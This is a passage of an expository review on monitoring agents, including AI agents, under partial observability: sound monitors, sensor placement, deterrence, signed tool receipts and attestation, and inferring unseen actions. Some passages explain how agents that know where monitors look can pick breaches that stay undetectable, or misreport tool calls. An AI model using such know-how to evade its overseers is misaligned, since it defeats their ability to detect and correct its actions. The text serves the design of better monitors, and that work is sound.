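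An observed action proves a breach only if the clause applied at the time. If the buyer may have consented to the resale in a message that the monitor can't see, the monitor can't tell from the resale alone whether a breach occurred. Criado and Such therefore let their monitor apply a norm only when it is certain that the norm's condition holds.

Partial observability makes a broken obligation harder to establish than a broken prohibition. A seller that never delivers can always suggest that the delivery took place where the monitor couldn't observe it, and a sound monitor can't rule this out. A seller that breaks a resale ban has to hide every resale, because observing one is enough to establish the breach.

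#### Showing that nothing is missing

Kekatos and colleagues describe what is needed to show that a record is complete. Each source numbers its events in order. If the monitor receives event 7 but not event 6, it can tell that event 6 is missing, but not whether it is lost or late. Numbering alone doesn't reveal the loss of the most recent event, because no later number exposes the gap. Each source therefore also sends a regular report with the time and the number of its latest event. If a report doesn't arrive, the monitor treats that source as silent and gives no all-clear for that period.

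These reports require little communication, since one short message per source in each period is enough, however many events occur. Some messages are still necessary because the monitor can't tell whether a silent source has something to report. Kekatos and colleagues tested their design on a simulated surveillance task in which a language model planned the movements of a robot swarm. When they introduced faults, their monitor never reported that its evidence was complete and no violation had occurred when one had. A simpler monitor, which used whatever evidence arrived, made this error three times.

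To prove that a seller failed to deliver by step 5, a monitor would need reports of this kind from every courier, covering the whole time up to step 5. It would also need an up-to-date list of couriers. If a new one started work at step 3 and nobody told the monitor, the report might have travelled with that courier. Kekatos and colleagues therefore require that the monitor also receive evidence of changes in membership.

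Their guarantees assume that sources number their events honestly. This is reasonable for robots with a single owner, but a seller that keeps its own sales log can resell a report without numbering the sale, which leaves no gap in the log. In a contract between strangers, the numbering is much more useful if it comes from a bank, a courier or the marketplace.

### What can be missing from the picture

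So far the hidden fact has been an action or part of a state, but a monitor can also be unsure who acted, when they acted, or whether a record is true.

| What is hidden | What the monitor has | Traces that fit |
|---|---|---|
| An action | A sales log that covers only public sales | The seller kept the report exclusive, or resold it privately |
| Part of a state | A car at "60 or 70" | The car was at 60, or at 70 |
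| The actor | A resale from an account that two sellers share | The first seller resold the report, or the second did |
| The timing | A message sent at noon that arrived between 12:09 and 12:11 | It met the ten-minute deadline, or missed it |
| A lost record | No log entry for step 4 | The seller delivered at step 4, or did not |
| A false record | A log entry for a delivery | The seller delivered, or somebody forged the entry |

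A monitor can sometimes establish that a breach occurred without knowing which agent committed it. For example, if it knows that one of two sellers resold, and both had promised not to, it can report a breach, but its verdict on each seller is undetermined.

Uncertain timing can hide the order of events as well as a missed deadline. In *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2024), Henry, Jéron and colleagues study systems whose components each have their own clock. Because these clocks never agree perfectly, the researchers' monitors treat each timestamp as an interval and consider every order of events that the intervals allow. If the buyer consented to a resale between 12:00 and 12:02, and the seller resold the report between 12:01 and 12:03, the consent may have come too late.

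The definition assumes that every query gets an answer at every step, so it needs a small change to handle lost records. Many monitors treat a missing fact as false, which is the closed-world error again. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) avoids this by using two symbols for each fact, one for "true" and one for "false". If the monitor can't tell which applies, the value is undefined. A designer also has to treat the loss as an unseen event in the trace, so that the gap at step 4 is consistent with both history A and history B.

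The definition does not cover false records, because it assumes that every answer is true. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) describes a monitor as a function that assigns to each trace the set of traces the monitor treats as possible. The monitor is correct if this set always includes the trace that actually occurred. A correct monitor is sound for every clause, because if every trace in the set breaches the clause, the actual trace does too.

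A faulty camera can lead the monitor to a false verdict without anyone lying. If the camera reads 60 mph as 80, only a trace at 80 fits the reading, and the monitor reports a breach by a driver who kept to the limit. Its reasoning is valid, but the false reading has ruled out the real trace. If the camera reports the car at two positions at once, no possible trace fits and the monitor can tell that its evidence is wrong, but it can't detect a forged record this way when the record fits an ordinary trace. It could allow for forgery by also considering every trace in which a record is false, but nearly all its verdicts would then be undetermined unless it had reason to trust some sources more than others.

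## Adding observation or changing the contract

If a camera can't tell 60 from 70 mph, the road's operator can add equipment that can, or set a limit that the present camera can enforce. Similarly, a marketplace can observe more or ask agents to promise only what it can check. Either remedy has to be in place before the agents act, because neither can recover an event that went unobserved.

### Combining monitors

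Suppose a buyer hires two sellers and the contract requires exactly one of them to deliver. One monitor sees only the first seller's deliveries, and another sees only the second's. Each monitor always returns "undetermined" because the answer also depends on the seller it can't see, so a vote between them would be undetermined too.

Bulling and colleagues combine what the monitors have ruled out instead of their verdicts. Each monitor m assigns to the actual trace r a set m(r) of traces that it still considers possible. The combined monitor keeps only the traces that are in both sets:

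(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(r) = m₁(r) ∩ m₂(r)

If only the first seller delivers, the first monitor narrows the possible traces to "only the first" and "both", and the second narrows them to "only the first" and "neither". The only trace in both sets is "only the first", which is correct. Combining the monitors also identifies the correct trace for the other three outcomes, so the combined monitor is sound and complete, which Bulling and colleagues call sufficient.

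The simplest monitors in their framework report whether a single formula is true of the trace, and so sort all traces into two classes. Combining n of them can separate up to 2ⁿ classes. In their main example, two cars wait at opposite ends of a bottleneck and can't reverse. The left car must not drive on while the right car is still waiting, and the cars must never be on the bottleneck together. Each of three monitors checks one statement about the moment when the left car drives on:

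- **M1:** The right car is waiting and keeps waiting.
- **M2:** The right car is on the bottleneck and stays there.
- **M3:** The right car drives on at the same moment.

| What happens | M1 | M2 | M3 | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left car drives on while the right car waits | True | False | False | Yes |
| The left car drives on while the right car stays on the bottleneck | False | True | False | Yes |
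| Both cars drive on together | False | False | True | Yes |
| The left car drives on as the right car leaves, or later | False | False | False | No |
| The left car never drives on | True | True | True | No |

All three statements are trivially true in the last row, so a single monitor's "true" is compatible with both a breach and good behaviour. A single "false" is also compatible with both. The three readings together are always enough to tell whether a breach has occurred, because there is a breach exactly when one statement is true and the other two are false.

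This suggests a general test, which Bulling and colleagues prove correct. A set of monitors is sufficient if no combination of readings can occur both with and without a breach. Running the test is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether some subset of the available monitors is sufficient. A designer needs to do this computation only once, before the marketplace opens. A harder question in practice is which sufficient subset is cheapest, which the paper does not address because it assigns no costs to monitors.

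Intersection also depends on every monitor being correct, because if a faulty one rules out the actual trace, the combined monitor does too.

### Choosing what to watch on a limited budget

Criado and Such (2016), in *Selective Norm Monitoring*, study a monitor that can watch only some of the agents at a time. At each step, it predicts which actions each agent could take next. It then ranks the agents by the share of those actions that might break a prohibition or fulfil an obligation, multiplied by the share that certainly would.

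In their example, a file-sharing system forbids users to open a file that somebody else has open. User 1 can only log in, so the monitor assumes that action. User 2 has file 1 open and can upload, download or close it, none of which would break the rule. User 3 can log out, open file 1 or open file 2. Of these three actions, only opening file 1 would be a breach, so user 3 scores 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and the other two users score 0. A monitor that can watch only one user therefore watches user 3.

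Criado and Such compared this method with choosing agents at random. One set of simulations used up to 100 invented agents. Another used more than 2,900 real US state regulations on releasing patients' data, with simulated doctors who decided at random whether to check the law. The table gives the percentage of violations detected.

| Share of agents watched | Invented agents, random choice | Invented agents, prediction | Patient data, random choice | Patient data, prediction |
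|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 26 | 20 | 33 |
| 40% | 26 | 43 | 40 | 57 |
| 60% | 40 | 61 | 60 | 77 |
| 80% | 52 | 76 | 80 | 95 |

A quick, approximate form of prediction detected 57% more violations on average in the first setting and 32% more in the second. An exhaustive form did somewhat better in groups of up to five agents, but the computation it requires grows exponentially.

Agents in these simulations did not adjust their behavior based on whom the monitor was watching. A real seller that could compute the ranking would know when it was unobserved, so the advantage would probably shrink unless the marketplace chose whom to watch partly at random.

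Switching between agents also makes a missed delivery hard to prove, since the monitor has to watch the seller for the whole period. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, therefore picks a fixed set of sensors in advance. Her example is a smart home that forbids residents to raise or lower the thermostat, or to open a window while the air conditioning is on. A window sensor costs 1, a sensor on the air-conditioning controls costs 5, and the budget is 5. The window sensor alone detects no breaches, because it registers an open window but not whether the air conditioning is on.

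The expensive sensor covers both thermostat rules completely. It covers two of the three elements of the window rule, the conditions that start and end it, but not the opening of the window. Criado scores a set of sensors by adding these shares, which gives 1 + 1 + 2/3 = 8/3 for the expensive sensor and 1/3 for the cheap one.

Finding the best set of sensors within a budget is NP-hard, but the score has diminishing returns, meaning a sensor never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. A simple method therefore always reaches at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the best possible score. It fills the budget once by repeatedly picking the sensor that adds most to the score, fills it again by picking the one that adds most per unit of cost, and keeps the better set.

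It does much better than that in practice. In random simulations, it detected 7% to 16% more violations and fulfilments than a monitor that chose as many sensors as its budget allowed. In cases small enough for an exhaustive search, it detected 89% of what the best set did. A monitor that chose new sensors at every step detected slightly more in the random simulations, but on four standard planning problems the fixed set detected 17% to 114% more. A fixed set also lets the parties know before they sign which clauses the monitor can always check. In the larger simulations, a fifth of the full budget covered 30% of the clauses.

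In *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi give priority to the clauses whose breach does the most harm. Suppose the budget is 10. Breaching the delivery clause does 40 units of harm, and checking it takes a courier feed (6) and a bank feed (3). Breaching the refund clause does 10 units of harm, and checking it takes either an outside audit (3) or both the bank feed and a refund log (1).

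One of their heuristics starts with the most harmful clause and prices each clause separately. It spends 9 on delivery and then chooses the audit, which costs 3, over the bank feed and refund log, which would cost 4 together. The total exceeds the budget. Their other heuristic counts only the cost of equipment not yet bought and picks the clause with the most harm per unit of that cost. Once it has the bank feed, it needs only the refund log, and both clauses fit the budget exactly.

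Both heuristics handled almost 300 norms in under a second, while exhaustive search became impractical with far fewer. The heuristics also beat a baseline that ranked monitors by how many norms each could partly detect. The version that updates its costs was more accurate in almost all of the eight test domains. But Krzisch and colleagues assume that monitors can always see the result of an action, and Criado objects that they did not test how many breaches their placements catch once agents start acting.

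### Promising only what the monitor can check

If more observation is impossible or too expensive, the parties can weaken the clause. Alechina and colleagues give a method for doing this with as little loss as possible. The answers to a monitor's queries divide the possible states into groups that it can't tell apart. For any condition φ, there are two conditions that the monitor can check:

- The **inner approximation** φ⁻ is true in a group if φ is true in every state of the group.
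- The **outer approximation** φ⁺ is true in a group if φ is true in at least one state of the group.

When φ⁻ is true, φ is certainly true. When φ⁺ is false, φ is certainly false. The method replaces each part of a clause with one of these:

| | Original clause | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Obligation** | (c, O(φ), d) | (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻) |
| **Prohibition** | (c, F(φ), d) | (c⁻, F(φ⁻), d⁺) |

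Every replacement favours the agent. A duty starts only when its condition has certainly been met. Anything that might be performance counts as performance, and a deadline counts only once it has certainly arrived. For a prohibition, a violation counts only if it certainly happened, and the prohibition is treated as over as soon as it might have ended.

Suppose the clause is (paid, O(delivered), step5), but the monitor sees only payments above £100 and whether the network accepted the report for delivery. The network accepts every report that arrives, but it also accepts some that never arrive. The rewritten clause is (paid over £100, O(accepted), step5), so the seller is in breach only if it received more than £100 and the network had accepted nothing by step 5. This no longer protects buyers who paid £100 or less, or buyers whose reports are lost after the network accepts them.

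#### Why the rewriting is safe

Suppose a seller breaks a rewritten obligation. Then c⁻ was true at some step, φ⁺ has been false ever since, and d⁻ is now true. It follows that:

1. c was true at that earlier step, so the original duty had started.
2. φ has been false ever since, so the seller has not performed it.
3. d is true now, so the deadline has arrived.

The seller has therefore broken the original obligation too, perhaps at an earlier step if the monitor could not immediately be sure of the deadline. A similar argument applies to prohibitions. The method can miss breaches, but it never leads to what Alechina and colleagues call unfair punishment.

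They also prove that no other safe clause of this form, written with the same queries, catches more breaches. A clause that caught an extra breach would have to be stricter somewhere, for instance by forbidding a group of states that φ⁻ leaves out. But φ⁻ leaves out a group only if φ is false in at least one of its states. An agent could pass through that state without breaking the original clause, and would still violate the stricter one. The proof requires a clause to be safe in every environment that fits the stated background knowledge. A stricter clause might safely catch more breaches in one environment by coincidence, but it could become unfair as soon as agents gained a new move.

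#### The road again

On the ring road, the obligation is to be at position 2 at 60 mph before reaching position 3. The camera puts 60 and 70 in one group and 80 in another. No group contains only cars at 60, so φ⁻ is never true. The outer approximation φ⁺ is "at position 2 at 60 or 70 mph". (The paper prints the other group at this point, but its own definition gives this one.) The rewritten obligation is

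(p1, O(p2 ∧ (s60 ∨ s70)), p3)

and only a car at 80 breaks it. Rewriting the prohibition gives the same result, because φ⁻ is then "at position 2 at 80 mph".

The new rule clears drivers at 60, who used to get "undetermined", and shows everyone which limit the operator can enforce. However, it makes 70 mph legal and catches no additional drivers, since the camera could already prove a breach at 80.

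Finding the best approximation can take a long time. The method of Alechina and colleagues lists every possible description of a state, and the number of descriptions can grow exponentially with the number of queries and facts. They show that the problem is at least as hard as interpolation, which means finding a formula that lies logically between two others and uses only their shared vocabulary. Some interpolants are exponentially long if at least one problem in both NP and coNP has no circuits of subexponential size. The hardness result depends on this assumption, which is unproven but which they describe as standard in cryptography. Whether or not it holds, the calculation is easy for a clause with only a few facts.

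Criado and Such raise a more practical objection, that nobody may be free to change the norm. A marketplace can't rewrite a privacy law, and one party can't rewrite a signed contract. Even then, the approximation is useful as a policy for penalties. For example, the limit stays at 60, but the operator fines only cars at 80. But drivers who work this out can treat the limit as 70.

### How much detection deters a breach

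A self-interested agent that keeps its gain from a breach even when caught will comply if

gain < probability of detection × sanction

The provider from the first section gains £15 by dropping a client and risks a £40 penalty, so the marketplace has to detect more than 37.5% (15/40) of such breaches to deter them. If detection rates matched those that Criado and Such found for invented agents, watching 40% of providers at random would detect 26% of breaches. The expected penalty would be £10.40, less than the £15 gain, so the provider would switch clients. Choosing the same number of providers by prediction would detect 43% of breaches, which raises the expected penalty to £17.20, and the provider would comply. Random choice would need to cover about 60% of providers to deter the breach.

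The condition has to hold for each way of breaking the contract, because an agent can choose the one that is hardest to detect. A monitor that catches every public resale and no private ones might catch half of all resales, but the expected penalty for a private resale would still be zero, however large the sanction.

Agents may also misjudge the probability of detection. Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014), in *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, simulated a 5 × 5 grid with a no-parking cell and actions that can have uncertain results. An agent that stops in the cell gains 0.5 if nobody detects it and loses 1 otherwise. Stopping therefore has a positive expected value when 0.5(1 − p) > p, which is when the detection probability p is below one third.

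Eleven agents each learned the best behaviour for a different detection rate, from 0 to 1, and then moved to a grid where the rate was 0.5. Agents that had learned at lower rates received more penalties than they expected, which gave them a reason to adjust. Those that had learned at higher rates had no such signal, because they never parked illegally and so couldn't find out how often they would be caught.

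Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes suggest that a marketplace could exploit this by monitoring newcomers closely at first and less closely later. With these payoffs, it could let the detection rate fall below one third and still deter agents that had learned to expect a higher one. This would save money only as long as agents didn't experiment or share information, and the study tested neither possibility.

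### Who pays for the monitoring

Fines could fund monitoring, but in an open marketplace an agent can avoid paying them by leaving and returning under a new identity. In *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) propose a system in which agents earn tokens by checking one another. Their example is a website with rules against material such as copyrighted images. An agent spends one token to submit a posting, and another agent may check it before it appears. New agents start with no tokens, so an agent gains nothing by leaving and rejoining.

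Suppose first that bad postings are accidents and make up a fraction b of the total. An agent that checks a posting earns 1/b tokens if it finds a violation and nothing otherwise. If 5% of postings are bad, it earns 20 tokens for each one it finds, or one token per check on average. Randomly chosen agents receive the submission fees and pay the rewards, which keeps the number of tokens constant. Nobody would bother to check if there were too many tokens, and agents could not afford to post if there were too few. If there are enough agents and they are patient enough, the system has an approximate equilibrium in which they check every posting and no violation appears.

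If a posting is worth 1 to the agent that submits it and a check costs α, checking every posting is worthwhile only if the harm from a violation exceeds (b + α)/b. With b at 5% and α at 0.1, the harm must be more than three times the value of a posting.

Perfect enforcement is impossible when violations are deliberate. If agents caught every bad posting, nobody would submit one, and checking would never earn a reward. Agents would then stop checking, and bad postings would be worthwhile again. The marketplace can instead make violation no more attractive than compliance. If a bad posting is worth κ times as much as a good one, the marketplace arranges a check with probability 1 − 1/κ. For κ = 4, that is 75%. A bad posting then gets through a quarter of the time and is worth 4 × 1/4 = 1 on average, the same as a good one.

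The designer also chooses a tolerable rate of bad submissions, and the marketplace checks more often when the actual rate rises above it. With a target of 2%, agents would catch three quarters of the bad submissions, and about 0.5% of all submissions would be violations that appear on the site. The system needs some bad submissions because checkers get paid for finding them. Simulations suggest that 1,000 agents are enough to keep the supply of tokens stable.

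This works for postings because an agent can inspect a posting before it does harm, and evidence of a violation is easy to verify. A missing delivery leaves nothing comparable to inspect. Some rules, such as a ban on offensive comments, also require judgement. For these, *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) adds peer prediction, which rewards agents according to how their judgements relate to those of others. The mechanism is designed to keep undetected violations rare even when checkers collude.

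### Identities, signed logs and attestation

The token system relies on every posting carrying a trustworthy signature. Since 2025, researchers have proposed ways to provide this and other evidence for AI agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) recommends agent IDs that would help investigators attribute an incident to an agent and link its sub-agents to it. If somebody had registered the link, a monitor could tell, for example, that the agent reselling a report is a sub-agent of the seller that promised not to resell it. Counterparties could refuse to deal with an agent that has no ID. However, IDs can be stolen, and attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users.

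An ID has to attach to something stable. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that an agent's behaviour can't serve as identification, because the same prompt can lead it to act differently each time. Standards bodies mostly treat agents as running software and issue them cryptographic credentials. An agent may also have separate identities in a financial market and a supply chain. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes uniting them in a single total identity. A breach in one market could then affect the agent's standing in the other.

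Signed logs would also show what the agent did and on whose authority. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes that the log entry for each significant action include the agent's permanent identifier, a digital fingerprint of important inputs, and the credentials that authorised the action. For the unwanted shirt, the entry would show that the agent relied on a permission granted weeks earlier. It would show the later instruction not to buy only if the log also covered that instruction.

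*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) deals with missing and altered entries. The software that runs an agent's tools issues one signed receipt per call. If the agent reports a call that never happened, no receipt matches it. If it claims five search results and the receipt records three, the claim doesn't match the receipt. If it leaves out a call, there is a receipt with no matching report. This comes close to the complete, numbered record that Kekatos and colleagues require, but only for calls that pass through the software, and only if the agent's owner can't tamper with that software.

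A seller's signature on a delivery record proves that someone with the seller's key signed it, not that the report arrived. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts attested by the receiver. The seller could then no longer invent a delivery on its own, though a dishonest buyer might withhold the receipt.

Attestation can also show which program produced an output. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes an identity document that lists an agent's components and how to verify each one. An outside party could confirm that a trading agent's output came from the declared language model and its prices from the declared feed, without trusting the company that hosts the agent. This would expose a seller that promised analysis from one model and used a cheaper one, but it would not establish whether the analysis was any good.

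Whether a monitor can demand such evidence depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems under one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A marketplace with agreed rules can make receipts a condition of entry. On the open internet, a seller can resell a report through a channel that issues no receipts.

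## Inferring unobserved actions from observed ones

When nobody can add receipts or rewrite the clause, a monitor may still be able to infer actions it missed from those it saw. An action needs certain conditions and has certain effects, so an observed action can reveal an earlier one that no sensor recorded. Criado and Such use this inference in a method that leaves both the norms and the sensors unchanged. In their example, the authorities rarely witness a black-market sale, but they can catch the seller laundering the money.

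Suppose an agent's account holds €100 and has no overdraft. If the agent later pays a €400 bill from it, at least €300 must have reached the account in between, although the monitor saw no deposit. If the contract forbids the agent from taking money from anyone but its client, and the client's complete records show no payment, the monitor has found a breach.

### Actions and partial states

Criado and Such describe an action by its preconditions, which must be true before it, and its effects, which are true afterwards. For a robot that moves from office X to office Y, these are:

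- **Preconditions:** The robot is in X, and a corridor leads from X to Y.
- **Effects:** The robot is in Y and no longer in X.

An action can also depend on what other agents do at the same time, for example when a desk takes two robots to lift. A set of simultaneous actions is consistent if the preconditions don't contradict one another, the effects don't contradict one another, every requirement about other agents' actions is met, and each agent performs exactly one action.

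The monitor keeps a partial state, which lists the facts known to be true and those known to be false. It treats all other facts as unknown rather than false, which avoids the closed-world error. If it observed every agent's action, it adds the effects of those actions and carries over all the facts they left unchanged. If it missed any agent's action, it keeps only the effects of the actions it observed, because the missed action may have changed the other facts.

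In both cases, the monitor also looks one step ahead. The preconditions of the next observed actions must already have been true, so the monitor adds them to the earlier state. It therefore reaches its verdict on each step one step late.

### Three robots and six offices

In the example that Criado and Such work through, three robots answer requests in offices a to f. Cameras cover the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f. To avoid collisions, a rule forbids a robot to move into an office that another robot occupies when the move begins. The robots make two moves each:

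| Robot | Start | First move | Filmed? | Second move | Filmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a to b | Yes | b to c | Yes |
| 2 | d | d to a | No | a to e | No |
| 3 | e | e to a | No | a to b | Yes |

The monitor knows where the robots started, but the only first move it sees is robot 1's. Robots 2 and 3 both broke the rule on their first moves, because they set off for office a when robot 1 was in it. A monitor that relies on the footage of the first moves reports neither violation.

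The second moves supply the missing evidence about robot 3. From e, it could have gone to a, d or f. A camera then filmed it leaving a, and a robot can't be in two offices at once, so its first move must have taken it to a. The monitor now knows which forbidden move robot 3 made. Criado and Such call this an identified violation. (Robot 3's filmed move into b also broke the rule, since robot 1 was still there, but detecting that takes no inference.)

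No camera filmed robot 2, but its only exits from d led to a and e, which robots 1 and 3 occupied at the start, so it broke the rule whichever way it went. This is a discovered violation, meaning the monitor knows the agent performed some forbidden action but not which one.

Robot 3 could have complied by going to f, which was empty, but robot 2 had no permitted move. Criado and Such stress that their method detects violations and doesn't determine who is responsible for them. An agent may have only forbidden options because the norm is badly designed, or because of its own earlier actions, like a driver who overtakes legally and can then only finish by speeding.

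### Full reconstruction

Criado and Such give two algorithms for this reasoning. Full reconstruction considers all the unseen agents together:

1. List every combination of actions that the unseen agents could have performed, with one action for each agent.
2. Discard any combination that is inconsistent with the observed actions or with the known facts before and after the step.
3. Keep the actions that appear in every remaining combination.
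4. Add these actions to the observations, and their preconditions and effects to the known facts.

If S₁ to Sₖ are the remaining combinations, the reconstructed actions are S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ. In the example, robot 2 had two possible moves and robot 3 had three, which makes six combinations. Only two of them put robot 3 in a:

- Robot 2 moves to a, and robot 3 moves to a.
- Robot 2 moves to e, and robot 3 moves to a.

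They share robot 3's move, so the monitor adds it to the record. The monitor also rules out b, c and f as robot 2's location, which may help it reconstruct the next step.

The published version of full reconstruction misses robot 2's breach because step 3 compares actions, and robot 2 goes to a different place in each of the two combinations. Robot 2 commits a breach in both, so a monitor that compared verdicts instead would report it from the same evidence.

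A more serious problem is the number of combinations of actions. If k agents go unseen and each has m possible actions, there are mᵏ combinations. For 250 unseen robots with three exits each, that is 3²⁵⁰, or about 10¹¹⁹.

Criado and Such give a different worst-case formula. Its base is the number of agents, and its exponent is the number of kinds of action times the number of ways to carry out each kind. If the number of ways counts one agent's options, the base and exponent are reversed. For 20 agents with two options each, the formula gives 20², or 400, but there are 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. If the number of ways counts all the agents' options together, the formula is a valid but very loose upper limit. Either way, full reconstruction is practical only when few agents go unseen.

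### Approximate reconstruction

Approximate reconstruction avoids the combinations by considering one agent at a time:

1. For each unseen agent, list every action that fits the known facts before and after the step.
2. If an agent has only one action on its list, conclude that it performed that action, and add the action's preconditions and effects to the known facts.
3. Repeat, because the new facts may rule out actions on other agents' lists. Stop when a pass settles nobody.
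4. If every action on a remaining agent's list is forbidden, report a discovered violation. If every action on it is obligatory, report that the agent has fulfilled an obligation.

This catches both robots. Robot 3 has one action on its list, and robot 2 has two forbidden ones.

Each pass except the last settles at least one agent, so there are at most about as many passes as agents. Each pass checks every unsettled agent's possible actions. The number of checks therefore grows with the square of the number of agents, multiplied by the number of actions open to each. For 250 robots with three exits, that is fewer than 200,000 checks.

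Approximate reconstruction can miss breaches that can be detected only by checking how agents' actions fit together. Suppose an unseen robot either helped to lift a desk, which takes two robots, or breached its contract by entering an occupied office. If the only other unseen robot was busy elsewhere, full reconstruction rules out the lift and proves the breach. Approximate reconstruction doesn't check whether the robot had a partner, so it leaves both possibilities open.

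After discovering a violation, the monitor may still have to record a particular action. Criado and Such suggest that a system that presumes innocence should choose the action that breaks the least important norm. That choice can be wrong. In their preprint, the monitor incorrectly records robot 2 as going to e, but it correctly finds that robot 2 broke the rule. A finding like this may be enough for the marketplace to suspend an agent or watch it more closely.

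### How many more breaches inference found

Criado and Such tested both algorithms in simulations and published the results in a 2015 preprint and a 2017 journal article. In one set of tests, robots moved around randomly generated buildings, choosing at random from the moves available to them. The researchers ran each simulation 100 times, for 100 steps each time, and compared the algorithms with a plain monitor that used only the filmed moves. The large buildings had up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The small ones, where full reconstruction was feasible, had up to ten offices and five robots.

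The table shows the percentage of violations that each monitor detected. For approximate reconstruction, the number before the plus sign is the percentage identified, and the number after it is the percentage discovered.

| Corridors filmed | Large: plain | Large: approximate | Small: plain | Small: full | Small: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 + 9 | 16 | 32 | 32 + 6 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 + 12 | 32 | 68 | 67 + 5 |
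| 60% | 55 | 71 + 10 | 56 | 88 | 88 + 3 |
| 80% | 78 | 91 + 4 | 76 | 99 | 99 + 0 |

In large buildings with 40% of corridors filmed, inference raised the detection rate from 31% to 52%. Without inference, a monitor needed cameras in about 60% of corridors to do as well. With no cameras, every method found nothing because there were no observations to reason from. In small buildings with 40% of corridors filmed, full reconstruction raised the detection rate from 32% to 68%. Approximate reconstruction did slightly better because it also reports discovered violations.

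Inference helps most when agents have few options. In another test with large buildings, Criado and Such varied the number of corridors and placed the cameras at random. When there were only as many corridors as offices, approximate reconstruction identified 98% of violations, compared with 51% for the plain monitor. When corridors connected every pair of offices, it identified 49% and discovered another 7%, compared with 42% for the plain monitor.

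The researchers also generated random scenarios with up to 50 kinds of action and a mixture of obligations and prohibitions. Some actions required other agents to act at the same time, and different actions could affect the same facts. There were up to 500 agents in the large scenarios and up to five in the small ones. The results are again percentages of violations:

| Chance of observing an action | Large: plain | Large: approximate | Small: plain | Small: full | Small: approximate |
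|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 36 + 8 | 20 | 44 | 33 + 1 |
| 20% | 18 | 50 + 6 | 23 | 50 | 37 + 0 |
| 40% | 35 | 62 + 6 | 32 | 56 | 45 + 0 |
| 60% | 49 | 70 + 2 | 42 | 68 | 55 + 0 |
| 80% | 65 | 78 + 2 | 56 | 78 | 69 + 0 |

Here full reconstruction clearly beat approximate reconstruction, because it could use the connections between agents' actions. These monitors detected breaches even at 0% because they could always tell when an agent stood still, so they knew who had acted even when they couldn't see what the agent did. Each agent also had one or more roles, and each role allowed at most about a tenth of the actions, which often left few possibilities.

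Approximate reconstruction has less of an advantage over the plain monitor when agents can take many kinds of action, as they usually can in a real marketplace. In the large scenarios with only two kinds of action, it detected 98% of violations, compared with 53% for the plain monitor. With 128 kinds, it detected 39%, compared with 31%.

### Why the inference is sound and what can break it

If their assumptions hold, neither algorithm flags an innocent agent, because both always keep what really happened among the possibilities. The correct monitors that Bulling and colleagues define do the same. An action common to every remaining combination must therefore have happened, and an agent whose list of possible actions contains only forbidden ones must have broken a norm. The inference fails if the monitor discards what really happened.

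The robots in the example can't stand still. If they could, robot 2 might have stayed in d, and the monitor could not infer that it had breached its contract. An unlisted corridor from d to an empty office would also prevent that inference. The evidence against robot 3 is stronger because the camera filmed it leaving a, so it must have entered a earlier.

A monitor can draw wrong conclusions if its model of an action is wrong. Criado and Such assume that an action always has the same effects, but if a motor can fail, robot 2 may have set off for office a and never arrived. In that case, it broke the rule only if the rule forbids trying to enter an occupied office, not just entering one.

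The method also assumes that only the agents' actions change anything. If a technician carried robot 3 from e to a, the monitor would report a breach that robot 3 did not commit.

If a sensor error makes the camera identify another robot leaving *a* as robot 3, the monitor will conclude that robot 3 entered *a*, although robot 3 may have gone to *f*. The mistake can also affect later inferences, because the monitor treats reconstructed actions as observations when it reasons about later steps.

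If no action on the monitor's list fits what it knows about an unseen agent, the pseudocode for approximate reconstruction skips that agent. A designer could instead have the monitor raise an alarm, similar to the "out-of-model" verdict of Cimatti and colleagues.

The simulations could not measure how often these problems occur, because the monitors had the correct list of actions and their observations were accurate. The results show how many more breaches the method can detect with a perfect model, but they do not measure false accusations with an imperfect one.

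Strategic agents can't make the inference unsound, because it covers every possible action regardless of motive. But an agent that knows where the cameras are can choose breaches for which permitted actions could also explain what the monitor sees. If robot 3 had left a through the unfilmed corridor to e, as robot 2 did, the monitor couldn't have placed it in a. As far as the monitor could tell, the robot's first move might then have been the permitted one to f, so the verdict would have stayed undetermined. Criado and Such's robots moved at random, so the reported detection rates are probably too high for agents that try to avoid detection.

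### Inferring the hidden steps of AI agents

Nobody can list everything an AI agent with a web browser might do, so researchers have tested whether AI models can infer a hidden action from its visible effects. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) showed eight models pairs of screenshots taken just before and after an action on a computer. The models had to identify the action as a click, drag, scroll, typed text or keyboard command, and give its details.

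The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 0.80 across the five types, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.96 on clicks but only 0.75 on drags, and it named the exact keyboard command in 46% of cases. Real screens would be harder. Pillai and colleagues kept only 1,550 of 2,732 candidate pairs, because different actions can produce the same visible change, and delays or background events can hide an action's effect. Some actions, such as saving a file, may not change the screen at all.

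A model that must always name an action guesses when a sound monitor would answer "undetermined". Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using saved logs of AI agents that handled simulated bank transfers. Two models had to work out which earlier record an agent had cited as its source for a detail such as an account number. The agents cited records by short labels, and in 28 cases answering required a table that linked labels to records.

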